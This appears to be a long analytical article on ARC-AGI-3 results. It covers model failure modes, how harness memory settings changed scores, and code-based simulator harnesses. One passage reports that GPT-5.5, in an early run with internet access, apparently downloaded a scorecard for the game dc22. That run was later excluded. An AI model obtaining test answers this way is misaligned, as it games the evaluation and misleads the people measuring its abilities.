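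ARC Prize's second example of a level won without learning the game is ar25, and it fits less well. According to the study, Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and cleared level 1. Level 2 added an axis that the player can move. Opus discovered this at step 227, but then lost the idea and started inventing rules about punching holes and needing a flip. ARC Prize writes that success on level 1 had hidden a missing or distorted piece of knowledge, but Opus could hardly have learned about the movable axis on level 1. A model can also lose an idea because the harness has deleted the text containing it, which OpenAI later gave as part of the reason that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn.

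Opus scored 2.04% on ka59, where it had misread the controls from the start, and only 0.15% on ar25, where it had read them correctly. Its ka59 score was higher mainly because it needed so few actions to complete level 1.

### Did the two models fail in different ways?

ARC Prize summed up the difference between the models by saying that Opus 4.7 "had the wrong compression", while GPT-5.5 "failed to compress". Compression here means reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus quickly spotted how things worked and settled on a theory, often a false one, which it then pursued aggressively. In cn04, for example, it spent its opening moves clicking around, acting on a theory about timers and conversions.

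GPT-5.5 produced a wider range of ideas than Opus 4.7, including more of the right ones, but didn't turn them into plans. On ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then moved on to ideas based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. On ka59, it correctly identified the two target outlines and the switchable second piece, a better reading than Opus 4.7's, but never acted on it consistently.

A footnote to the study makes this comparison much less secure. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces under the default test, so ARC Prize ran it separately in what it calls "analysis mode", a setup meant to draw out fuller descriptions of how the model interpreted the game and chose its moves. The remarks about GPT-5.5's thinking come from those runs, while all the scores come from the standard harness. Taken literally, the footnote means that the text about Breakout and the 0% score printed beside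 it come from different runs of ls20. If the difference between the models did hold in general, a developer could use it by prompting Opus to doubt itself more and encouraging GPT-5.5 to choose.

The request may have caused some of the wandering. A model asked to describe how it interprets a strange board will naturally mention what the board looks like, and will do so repeatedly if asked on every turn. Opus wrote its text without this extra request. ARC Prize doesn't give the wording of the analysis prompt or report whether GPT-5.5 made similar moves in the two modes. If it did, the text would be a more believable guide to the scored games.

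How GPT-5.5 played in the scored games is unclear. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published a month later, explained that GPT and Gemini models had been answering the original prompt with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models thought out loud in their replies. The standard harness carries forward only what a model writes in its reply, so a GPT model that wrote "ACTION1" had no record of its earlier theories. Opus could see its theories on every turn, at least until the harness dropped them. Even if the two models reasoned in the same way, one would expect Opus to stick to its theories, right or wrong, and GPT-5.5 to keep starting again.

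ARC Prize changed the prompt in June to state explicitly that the model could carry information forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated the cost at $40,000, so GPT-5.5's score is still from the old prompt.

GPT-5.5 may have shown the opposite fault in another setup. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents (2026)* describes a system in which GPT-5.5 wrote a program to represent each game, tested it, and used it to plan. The system fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on the public set. One suggested explanation for the remaining failures is that the model committed too early to a wrong or overly specific theory, the fault ARC Prize found in Opus. This is only a hypothesis, and a system built around writing a program pushes a model to commit to a theory. But it suggests that the software around GPT-5.5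 has a good deal of influence on whether the model appears indecisive or stubborn.

Opus 4.7 also did far better in the setup used by Wu and colleagues, where it cleared 116 of the 183 public levels and scored 46.82%. ARC Prize states that the models "can't" anchor an observation in a world model and are "unable" to learn from a win. Given Opus 4.7's result, these statements are too broad, and they describe how the models played in a setup with no tools and little memory.

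### What changed with Opus 4.8

ARC Prize read Claude Opus 4.8's games in the same way on 1 June 2026. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the withheld games, a record at the time. ARC Prize thought it treated the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures.

The improvement was clearest on ar25. By frame 5, Opus 4.8 had written that the blue piece moved left by 3 while the orange one moved right by 3, and that the two were reflections about column 31. The reflection explains the opposite moves, because a piece in column $x$ has its partner in column $62 - x$. Opus 4.8 cleared level 1 in 24 actions, compared with 136 for Opus 4.7. If ARC Prize applied its usual cut-off of five times the human baseline to the Opus 4.7 run, the baseline was at least 28 actions, which is more than Opus 4.8 used.

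On dc22, a maze game, Opus 4.7 used 295 actions and 17 resets without working out which object it controlled. At frame 30, Opus 4.8 worked out that switches connected the parts of the maze, which it called a breakthrough, and it went on to clear three levels. On level 4, it spent about 490 actions on five theories that contradicted one another, with long runs of the same click. By the same reasoning about the cut-off, the human baseline for that level was probably about 100 actions or more, so the level is long for people too.

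ARC Prize presented this as a new failure mode, in which the model misunderstood why it had won the early levels and then committed to a wrong sub-goal. The details it gave don't show that very well. Opus 4.8 seems to have been right about the switches, and ARC Prize doesn't say what the model misunderstood on the first three levels. Five contradictory theories in one level also sound less like commitment than like the drifting ARC Prize had attributed to GPT-5.5 a month earlier, so an Opus model could evidently do both.

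Types of failure are also hard to compare between models that reach different levels. Opus 4.7 never reached level 4 of dc22, so nobody knows what mistakes it would have made there. A stronger model will often make new kinds of mistakes simply because it reaches harder levels.

ARC Prize's testing notes suggest that Opus 4.8 played under the revised prompt. If so, the two models being compared also had different prompts. That probably mattered less for Claude models, which were already writing notes, than for GPT models.

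### What ARC Prize didn't report

The June analysis contradicts the May study about what Opus 4.7 understood. In May, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 had correctly read the mirrored movement on ar25 by step 4 and identified the structure "almost immediately". In June, it wrote that the same model cleared the same level by brute force and "never verbalized the rule".

The May and June readers may have looked at different runs, or they may have applied different standards to the same run. Noticing that two pieces moved in opposite directions may have counted as understanding in May but not in June, when Opus 4.8's exact formula was available for comparison. If the June reading is right, ar25 is an example of the first failure mode, recognizing a local effect without finding the general rule, and the May study misclassified it under the third.

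Disagreements like this are normal when people sort complicated material into categories, so researchers usually have two or more readers label the same cases independently and report how often they agree. ARC Prize's May study does not report this figure, how often the human check overturned a finding by the coding agents, or whether a person checked every finding or only a sample.

ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure mode occurred. It calls the first one the most dominant pattern, which could mean 50 of the 160 replays or 120. The categories also overlap. For example, a model that treats cd82 as a game about sand has both borrowed the wrong game and failed to work out what the paint is for. Without a rule for choosing between the labels, a count would be hard to interpret. ARC Prize names eight model-and-game pairs when discussing the failure modes and their contrasts, but doesn't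 explain how it picked them.

ARC Prize released its analysis package with the study, and anyone can watch the public replays and relabel them. But outside readers may have less text than ARC Prize did because, according to its *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the test software shortens long replies and reasoning before uploading them.

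## GPT-5.6 Sol: when the test software caused the confusion

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* prompted OpenAI to look at replays of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI saw the same kind of muddled play. In a post of 29 July 2026, OpenAI traced much of the confusion to the test software, which deleted the model's reasoning after every move and, later in a game, its oldest moves. When OpenAI stopped both deletions and ran the public games again, Sol's score nearly tripled.

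### Why the low score was puzzling

Sol officially scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This seemed odd because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It had also beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended, so it could handle at least some new games.

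One explanation for the low score was that ARC-AGI-3 tests an ability AI models lack. Earlier in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called 7.8% "terribly low" and described the benchmark as requiring "fluid" intelligence, which AI struggles with. It also said that humans reliably score above 90%, nearly twice the 48% that OpenAI later estimated for a typical tester.

Sol's replays seemed to support this explanation. The model spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

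### What the model lost on each turn

On the first turn, the harness sends Sol the instructions and the opening frame. Sol reasons privately about what the objects might be, then replies with a move and perhaps a short note. The harness plays the move and stores the reply but discards the private reasoning.

On the second turn, Sol receives the instructions, both frames and its own reply. The reply shows which key it pressed, but Sol no longer has its reasons, its prediction or its plan for the next few moves unless it wrote them down. It has to interpret the game again before choosing its next move. By turn 20, it is doing this with 20 frames. OpenAI thinks this is why the model took so long over each action.

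The second loss begins when the history passes 175,000 characters. The harness then drops the oldest messages to make room for new ones (rolling truncation). A frame has 4,096 cells, so it takes up at least 4,096 characters when the harness sends it in full. Since $175{,}000 / 4{,}096 \approx 42.7$, the model can see at most its last 42 frames. On turn 100, it can't see anything before about turn 59. One level of ka59 has a human baseline of 132 actions, so a model playing as efficiently as a typical successful person would lose sight of the start of the level long before finishing it.

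The model's notes disappear as well, because each note is in the same message as a move. If Sol wrote down a rule on turn 5 and never repeated it, the rule would be gone by turn 50. A model can keep a rule by copying it into newer replies, but it has to predict which rules it will need later.

### Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history

OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers. The harness includes the previous response's identifier in each new request, and OpenAI's servers use it to restore the reasoning behind that response. Sol therefore starts its second turn with its theory and plan, and only has to check them against the new frame. OpenAI found that Sol spent less time thinking before each action, learned better during a game and followed more coherent strategies.

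OpenAI replaced rolling truncation with compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the history grows too long. It also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but this made little difference because most of the text consists of grids, which its models read at one token per character. With compaction, the model can carry early discoveries into later levels. It also no longer spends much of the game with a nearly full history, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

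A summary can also preserve mistakes. If it includes a false rule but leaves out the frames that contradict it, the model no longer has the evidence it needs to correct the rule.

OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and runs ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, the same way. A model trained this way has had little need to repeat its conclusions in its replies, which may be why Sol's notes were so brief.

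These settings make the model's memory harder for outsiders to read. Under the standard harness, a reader with the full transcript can see everything a model carries over from earlier turns. With OpenAI's settings, the model also relies on hidden reasoning. According to Agentpedia, a guide for developers, OpenAI's interface returns the summary in encrypted form, so outsiders can't read that either.

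### The results, and which games they came from

With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens fits OpenAI's account. As an invented example, suppose that interpreting a game from scratch takes 3,000 tokens and updating an existing interpretation takes 400. Over 100 moves, a model that starts again every time produces 300,000 tokens, while one that keeps its reasoning produces $3{,}000 + 99 \times 400 = 42{,}600$, or about a seventh as many. The total cost may fall by less, because developers also pay for input tokens, and long histories of grids contain many of them.

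The most striking result came from cd82, the painting game that ARC Prize had used in May to illustrate models that had learned the controls but not the goal. With OpenAI's settings, Sol cleared all six levels, while no leading model on the game's official leaderboard had got past the first.

The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it shouldn't be compared with the 38.3%. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared them and concluded that the harness multiplied the model's score by about five, but the increase was a factor of 2.9 when both scores came from the same games.

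The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI published no semi-private score for Sol with the new settings. If Sol's semi-private score rose by the same factor as its public score, it would be about 22%, below Opus 5's. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but the published figures don't show that Sol beat Opus 5.

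### How much did each setting contribute?

OpenAI described the effect of each setting in words but gave a score only for the two together. Separating them would take four sets of runs, as Agentpedia points out:

| Private reasoning | Oldest history | Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | Dropped | 13.3% |
| Retained | Dropped | No published figure |
| Discarded | Summarised | No published figure |
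| Retained | Summarised | 38.3% |

OpenAI probably has a figure for the second row. It calls compaction its "next improvement" after retained reasoning and reports that compaction raised the score with fewer output tokens, which implies that it compared the result with an earlier run.

The two effects may not simply add up, because retained reasoning takes up space in the history. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn and each frame takes 4,096, a 175,000-token limit holds about 28 turns instead of 42. Without compaction, retaining reasoning could therefore make the model lose its early frames sooner, so compaction might help more when reasoning is retained.

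An agent can drop old messages and still do well. ARC Prize awarded one of its first milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs that keeps only the system prompt and recent history. This is weak evidence that Sol gained more from retained reasoning than from compaction. The Duck also writes code, which may give it another way to keep what it has learned, and it was competing with other contest entries, so we can infer little from its prize about how much Sol lost to truncation.

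### Two explanations for the same replay

Sol's original replays fit two explanations. Either the model couldn't work out unfamiliar rules, or it could, but the harness kept deleting what it had worked out. Both would likely produce slow play, repeated experiments and abandoned plans, so seeing these in a replay gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

If Sol couldn't learn the rules, it should still play badly once the deletions stop, but if it had been losing its conclusions, it should improve a lot. Its score rose by 25 percentage points, so the deletions seem to have caused much of the trouble.

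OpenAI arrived at the second explanation by examining how the harness handled the model's text, which the board doesn't show. Outsiders could have found the deletions too, because ARC Prize publishes the harness's code. But measuring how much the lost text mattered required a rerun, since Sol might have been able to recover the same conclusions easily from the frames.

The rerun's score of 38.3% is still below OpenAI's estimate for a typical person, and the remaining failures could come from the model or from other features of the setup. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 95.35% from Sol on the same public games without changing the model. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning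 setting and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat.

Sol could therefore solve nearly all the public games with enough help. But Schema tells the model to test its theories, and ARC-AGI-3 is partly meant to measure whether a model does that unprompted. A model that scores highly with Schema may still fail to test its theories without being told to.

### Which of the earlier failures this could explain

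ARC Prize found its three failure modes in games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but OpenAI reported a rerun only for Sol. Applying OpenAI's explanation to the May study therefore takes some guesswork.

Lost reasoning could explain some cases in which a model knows the controls but not the goal. A model often has to combine discoveries from different turns to make a plan, which is harder when it has lost its reasoning about them. Sol's success in cd82 is consistent with this. Lost reasoning is a less likely explanation for wrong guesses about the goal. In cn04, Opus 4.7 tried to make whole shapes overlap, and nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that it had found the real goal and forgotten it. Opus 4.8's failure in sk48 is a clearer example, because its simulator reproduced every move so far and the model still didn't know the goal.

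The harness might also have encouraged models to compare the games to familiar ones. A model that has to interpret the board from scratch on every turn will keep forming new first impressions, which may be part of why GPT-5.5 drifted from Tetris to Frogger to Pong in ar25. But the harness can't explain why a model thinks of Breakout on the first turn, when it has no earlier turns to forget.

Truncation is a good explanation for at least one case in which a model won a level without learning the game. In ar25, Opus 4.7 spent 136 actions on level 1 and discovered the movable axis of level 2 at step 227. It could see at most 42 frames, so by then it could see back only to about step 186 and none of level 1 was visible. The discovery would also have dropped out of view by about step 270 unless Opus wrote it down again. ARC Prize reported that the model later turned to invented rules about punching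 holes, as one might expect if it could no longer see the discovery. This reconstruction assumes that the character limit was the same in the spring and that both step counts come from the same run.

In level 2 of ka59, by contrast, Opus 4.7 still remembered the false theory about teleporting that it had held in level 1, and kept acting on it. Retaining its reasoning wouldn't have removed that theory and might have made the model less likely to abandon it.

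It isn't fully clear whether the harness also discarded the Claude models' reasoning. ARC Prize describes the standard harness as a provider-neutral interface in which models carry forward the notes they choose to keep, which implies that it did. The Decoder suggested that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already had, but didn't confirm it.

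Even if the harness treated every model alike, the loss would have hurt Claude models less, because they were already writing out their reasoning in their replies. So OpenAI's explanation is more convincing for GPT-5.5 than for Opus 4.7.

### The June prompt change

ARC Prize had already run into part of this problem in June, when it changed its prompt because GPT and Gemini models were replying with only a move. It said these replies "capped the signal" it could get from the models.

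The change appears in ARC Prize's public testing repository as "Update default system prompt". According to its description, the change was meant to invite the model to write down context alongside its action and to make clear that the harness will carry out the last action the model mentions.

According to ARC Prize's documentation, the harness accepts ordinary prose as long as it contains the name of an available action, so a reply that weighs up three actions is ambiguous. Under the new rule, a reply that ended "ACTION3 looks better than ACTION1" would presumably make the harness press ACTION1. Someone watching the replay would see a move that contradicted the text beside it and might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored its own reasoning.

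Asking for notes also changes how a model plays, because the notes are its memory. If it writes "the purple tile opens the gate", analysts can read that rule and the model can use it ten turns later. Scores may therefore have improved after June partly because of the prompt, especially for GPT and Gemini models. The leaderboard mixes scores from the two prompts.

The same problem affects the "analysis mode" that ARC Prize used to get fuller descriptions from GPT-5.5. If the harness carried those descriptions forward, GPT-5.5 had a memory in the games ARC Prize read that it lacked in the scored games. ARC Prize doesn't say whether the harness did this.

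The new prompt didn't solve Sol's problem. ARC Prize adopted it before testing Sol, so the model had presumably been told that its replies would carry forward, but OpenAI found only brief notes. It's reasonable to count this against the model, because it had a way to keep its conclusions and made little use of it.

### What counts as a fair test

ARC Prize favours one plain interface partly because it wants to test the model's own general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task, as The Decoder reported when the benchmark launched. After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize responded that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

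ARC Prize later made a stronger argument. The standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI, an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, the test is supposed to detect problems such as Sol's poor notes. Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.16% in the same month suggests that a model could do much better than Sol under the same constraints.

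OpenAI argues that tests rarely measure a model apart from its settings, and it recommends comparing models under the settings that best match how people use them in its products. Sol keeps its reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that deletes it reveals little about how Sol performs there. OpenAI also says it was previously surprised by low scores on another public benchmark, and found that a generic harness had dropped its models' reasoning there too. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since its advice includes moving developers from its older interface to its newer one, but that doesn't affect the result of the rerun.

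Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to "replicate the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers", human or AI. The people who tested the games didn't have to write down their thoughts to remember them on the next move, which is an argument for OpenAI's settings. But a model under the standard harness gets exact copies of its recent frames, and no human tester could have memorised dozens of grids. ARC Prize can't treat people and models identically, so it has to decide which differences matter for what it wants to measure.

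François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, suggested excluding harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general-purpose settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every user of the provider's interface can turn them on. He acknowledged that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was fine as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

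The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet did at least concede a point about the settings. He said that ARC Prize had gone back and forth with OpenAI about how to test its models, particularly over compaction, and welcomed OpenAI "starting to figure out the answer". But one can accept these settings and still think that the 7.8% is a correct measure of how Sol plays when its notes are its only memory.

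Chollet's rule clearly allows retained reasoning and compaction. It seems to exclude Schema, which its makers present as a way to play these games. Some other harnesses are harder to classify because they combine general software with task-specific instructions. When the company Symbolica announced an early result in March 2026, a commenter in the discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* objected that its harness had "a ton of knowledge encoded about the tasks at hand".

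Tools that run code are another difficult case, because a provider might offer one to all its users without having developed it for ARC-AGI-3, and Chollet's wording would then seem to permit it. Under ARC Prize's policy, such tools are off by default and testers must declare any they turn on. Sol gained a lot from writing and testing programs in Schema, so allowing code could affect scores more than the two memory settings did. ARC Prize later began reporting scores both with and without providers' memory features, but kept code execution out of its default tests.

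## Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra: what successful games show

Until July 2026, replays of ARC-AGI-3 games mostly showed models losing. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16% on the semi-private games under the standard harness. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting, "High", and reported that it completed five public games no model had beaten before. That claim presumably applies only to ARC Prize's own tests, because GPT-5.5 had already completed 15 public games in May inside a system that let it write and run programs.

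ARC Prize took the five wins as a sign of "strong logical reasoning". Readers can check such a description most easily when a model writes its rule almost as an equation. Opus 4.8 did this in its note about reflections in ar25, which a single frame could have disproved. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, wrote notes that are just as easy to check and cover far more of the game.

### Decoding Astra's notes

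Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up as it played. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but thought Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. Three of the published notes come from s5i5, a public game in which the player clicks controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. The game is hard enough that GPT-5.5 completed only two of its eight levels in the coding system that *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes.

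ARC Prize explains what each note covers. The readings of some individual symbols below are inferences.

| Fragment | Meaning | What to look for in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| L8 | Level 8, the last in the game | The level number beside the board |
| hub q2 | The hub is in rotation position 2 (q may stand for "quarter turn") | The hub's position now and after each rotation |
| (8↓) | Probably that the colour-8 mechanism points down | Its direction in this frame |
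| 14=1 | The colour-14 mechanism has length 1 | Its size in cells, which gives the size of one unit |
| extend8 to3 | Lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3 | Colour 8 growing to three units |
| 9−=(39,4) | A click at (39,4) shortens the colour-9 mechanism | A click there, followed by a shorter colour 9 |
| 14+=(59,11) | A click at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism | A click there, followed by a longer colour 14 |

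The plus sign here belongs with the 14, and the equals sign links that operation to a place on the screen, so this is not the "+=" that programmers use to mean "add to".

At frame 219, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The verbs already make a claim about the current frame. Colour 8 must be shorter than 3, or there would be nothing to extend, and colour 10 must be longer than 2. Writing $\ell_8$ and $\ell_{10}$ for the two lengths, the plan predicts this sequence:

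$$(\ell_8, \ell_{10}) \to (3, \ell_{10}) \to (3, 2) \to (1, 2)$$

A reader can step forward from frame 219 one action at a time and look for those three stages. If they appear in order, Astra had the right rules for the controls and was following its written plan. If a click changes the wrong mechanism, Astra had the wrong rule for that control. If colour 8 reaches 3 and Astra then does something else, it dropped the plan, and the reason may be in its next note.

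Astra's plan includes no reason for extending colour 8 and then shortening it again. The extension must have done something useful in between, perhaps moving an object or making room for colour 10. A reader would have to work out that purpose from the board to judge whether Astra understood the level.

ARC Prize doesn't say which harness the notes come from, but it describes them as notes Astra chose to carry forward, which is how the standard harness works. If they come from the standard harness, they belong to the runs in which Astra scored at most 62.7%, not the ones in which it scored 99.9%.

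The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was delighted to see Astra build them. But Marcus (2026) added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, "What we don't know is how robust that capability is." The handful of notes that ARC Prize picked out from two games are not enough evidence to show how robust it is.

### The same model under two harnesses

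ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with its standard harness and with a new one, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
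| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gap between the adapter and the standard harness is smallest at max and largest at low, because effort affects scores much more under the standard harness than with the adapter, where it has little effect.

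Games usually cost less to run at higher effort. A likely reason is that a model that hasn't worked out a level keeps playing until ARC Prize stops it, and has to reread a long history of grids before every move. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter in the 167 cases where it solved the same game at the same effort under both harnesses.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure and described the benchmark as saturated. Constantin (2026) objected to that kind of claim in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The objection is fair to the extent that the same model scored far lower without the adapter. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter preserves work the model has already done, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it contains any information about the games.

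### Fewer moves than people

At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because the baseline is a median, a typical successful player would beat it only about half the time.

RHAE, the benchmark's score, gives little credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline. A model that needs 48.3% of the baseline actions has a squared ratio of $(1/0.483)^2 \approx 4.3$, which the formula caps at 1.15. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that is slightly more efficient than people from one that needs half as many actions.

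Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more exploratory moves than people, even in games it could solve. It still sees this in brute-force players. Frontier models instead come close to an all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has grasped the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Replay readers can therefore look for a change from scattered tests to moving directly toward the goal.

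A model can finish games in few moves and still be expensive to run. At high effort with the adapter, Astra's run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if the total covers all 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Are the strongest games the hardest to read?

Astra scored best in games where it relied on reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read. In those games, it could return to a theory it had formed 50 moves earlier without having written the theory in a reply.

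The difference in readability is smaller than the difference in scores, though. Astra also reasons privately before each move under the standard harness, and readers see only the notes it keeps. Winning play is easier to follow than losing play because most moves make progress. But when a model wins in half as many moves, readers have fewer chances to test a theory about what it understood.

With reasoning effort set to "none", the model should reply without reasoning privately first, so the adapter would have had almost no hidden reasoning to preserve. Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% in these runs. Most of that increase must have come from something else, most likely compaction. OpenAI published no separate scores for its two memory settings in July, but these runs suggest that, at least for Astra, keeping a usable history mattered a great deal even without retained reasoning.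 The two harnesses might also differ in ways that ARC Prize didn't describe.

Oddly, under the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%). Perhaps when the model can't reason in private, it reasons in its reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it would reason briefly in private and write a short reply, and the private reasoning would be lost. If so, replays at "none" should contain much more visible working than replays at "low", and the adapter runs at "none" would be both very strong and fairly readable.

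ARC Prize gives no examples of the text from those runs and doesn't label its published notes by effort level, so this remains a guess. It also ran each setting only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. Comparing the notes from the two settings in the same public game would be a good test. Even if the notes at "none" were complete, the encrypted summary in the adapter games would still be hidden.

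### Games in which the model writes the rules as a program

Models can also store what they have learned in files that people can open, including programs that simulate the game.

Let $o_t$ be the frame that the game showed after $t$ moves and $a_t$ the next move. The model's program has its own state $\hat{s}_t$, its own rule $\hat{f}$ for updating that state, and a function $r$ that draws the state as a grid. The program passes a replay test if, for every recorded move,

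$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{s}_t, a_t) \quad \text{and} \quad r(\hat{s}_{t+1}) = o_{t+1}$$

The model can run this test as often as it likes, because it uses only moves it has already made.

The system in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* also checks predictions during play. When the model proposes a plan, a helper program plays it one move at a time, compares the frame predicted by the model's program with the real one, and stops at the first difference. Readers of the system's files can therefore see a move with its predicted and actual frames.

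Sergey Rodionov, who built the system, published the full run files. They include a run from an early version with internet access, in which GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game dc22. A board replay would show only the moves it made afterwards, which might be mistaken for insight. Rodionov closed this loophole and excluded the run from the results, but left it in the public files.

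Schema, the harness in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, also has models test their programs. Zeng and colleagues used it with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to reach 98.98%. But Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, point out that Schema's makers released logs only for the run they kept for each game. When they ran a game twice, they released only the better attempt, so the logs probably contain fewer wrong theories than the models had.

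PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University, saves every board, action and result in a log, along with a summary of the model's plan, and lets the model search the log with code. Its prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to build a simulator, but models often built one anyway. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote rules for how the blocks move and added a variable for switches when later levels introduced them. It then searched for routes of more than 50 actions. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

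Fable 5 came closer to a scientific test on level 7 of s5i5. It wrote a script that ran its recorded actions through its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and revised one of its rules.

ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG and described Astra's tools for tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with `maze_solver.py` for navigation. It wrote separate files for the combat rules (`combat_solver.py`) and the movements of the patrols (`patrol_solver.py`). With a fourth file, `sync_state.py`, it compared what it had predicted with what the game did. The files give a rough history of what Astra had worked out, and with timestamps, a reader could match each new rule to the moves that revealed it.

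The games can produce a lot to read, however. An agent built with Strands Agents, a software kit for making AI agents, used a harness based on PRO-LONG and wrote 734 scripts across the 25 public games, about 29 per game. Some of PRO-LONG's logs run to more than 320,000 lines.

### Is a working program better evidence than prose?

The best argument for writing theories as programs is that programs have to be specific. Opus 4.7 could write that a click in ka59 teleported the active piece without specifying what happened to the square the piece had left. If it had written that theory as code, the program would have had to draw that square, and would have drawn it empty. Comparing this prediction with the actual frame, where the first piece still stood, would have exposed the mistake on level 1.

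A reader can also run the program on positions that never came up in the game to see what the model would have expected there. If the program chose the moves, rerunning it should reproduce them. A prose explanation can't be checked against the play in this way. But a program may not have chosen the moves either, since the model in Rodionov's systems could ignore its planner and play directly.

Passing a replay test is limited evidence that a program has captured a game's rules, because a program could pass perfectly by storing every recorded frame and returning the right one each time. Models do a milder version of this when they add special cases to fit frames their rules don't explain. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) let models override visual details they couldn't explain, but had the software print a warning each time.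 He also acknowledges that matching past frames doesn't show that a program will predict new ones correctly.

A program may also predict every move and still not help the model win. In sk48, Opus 4.8 had a perfect simulator but never worked out the goal. Checking predictions doesn't always stop a model from fixating on a bad idea, either. In one of Rodionov's discarded runs, a model with the full set of checking tools took 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61.

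A program isn't necessary either. Rodionov compared four versions of the same coding agent on the public games. The first had to keep only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth added the replay tests and some templates. At both effort settings with GPT-5.5, the version that kept only text outscored the one that added a program, 58.85% to 51.16% and 72.51% to 69.70%. The version with replay tests did best in every comparison, although sometimes by less than a point.

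With GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, the text-only version completed all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, compared with a combined human baseline of 17,135. The version with replay tests needed 7,758 actions but used more than three times as much compute, by Rodionov's measure. All four versions could run code, so the text-only agent may have written throwaway scripts. The experiment compares keeping a prose description with maintaining a program. It shows that a model can understand these games well enough to win them all without keeping a simulator, but not how well the model would do without code.

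When a model uses a program to solve a game, it is also unclear how much of the understanding is the model's own. A search can find a 50-move route that neither the model nor most people could work out in their heads. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

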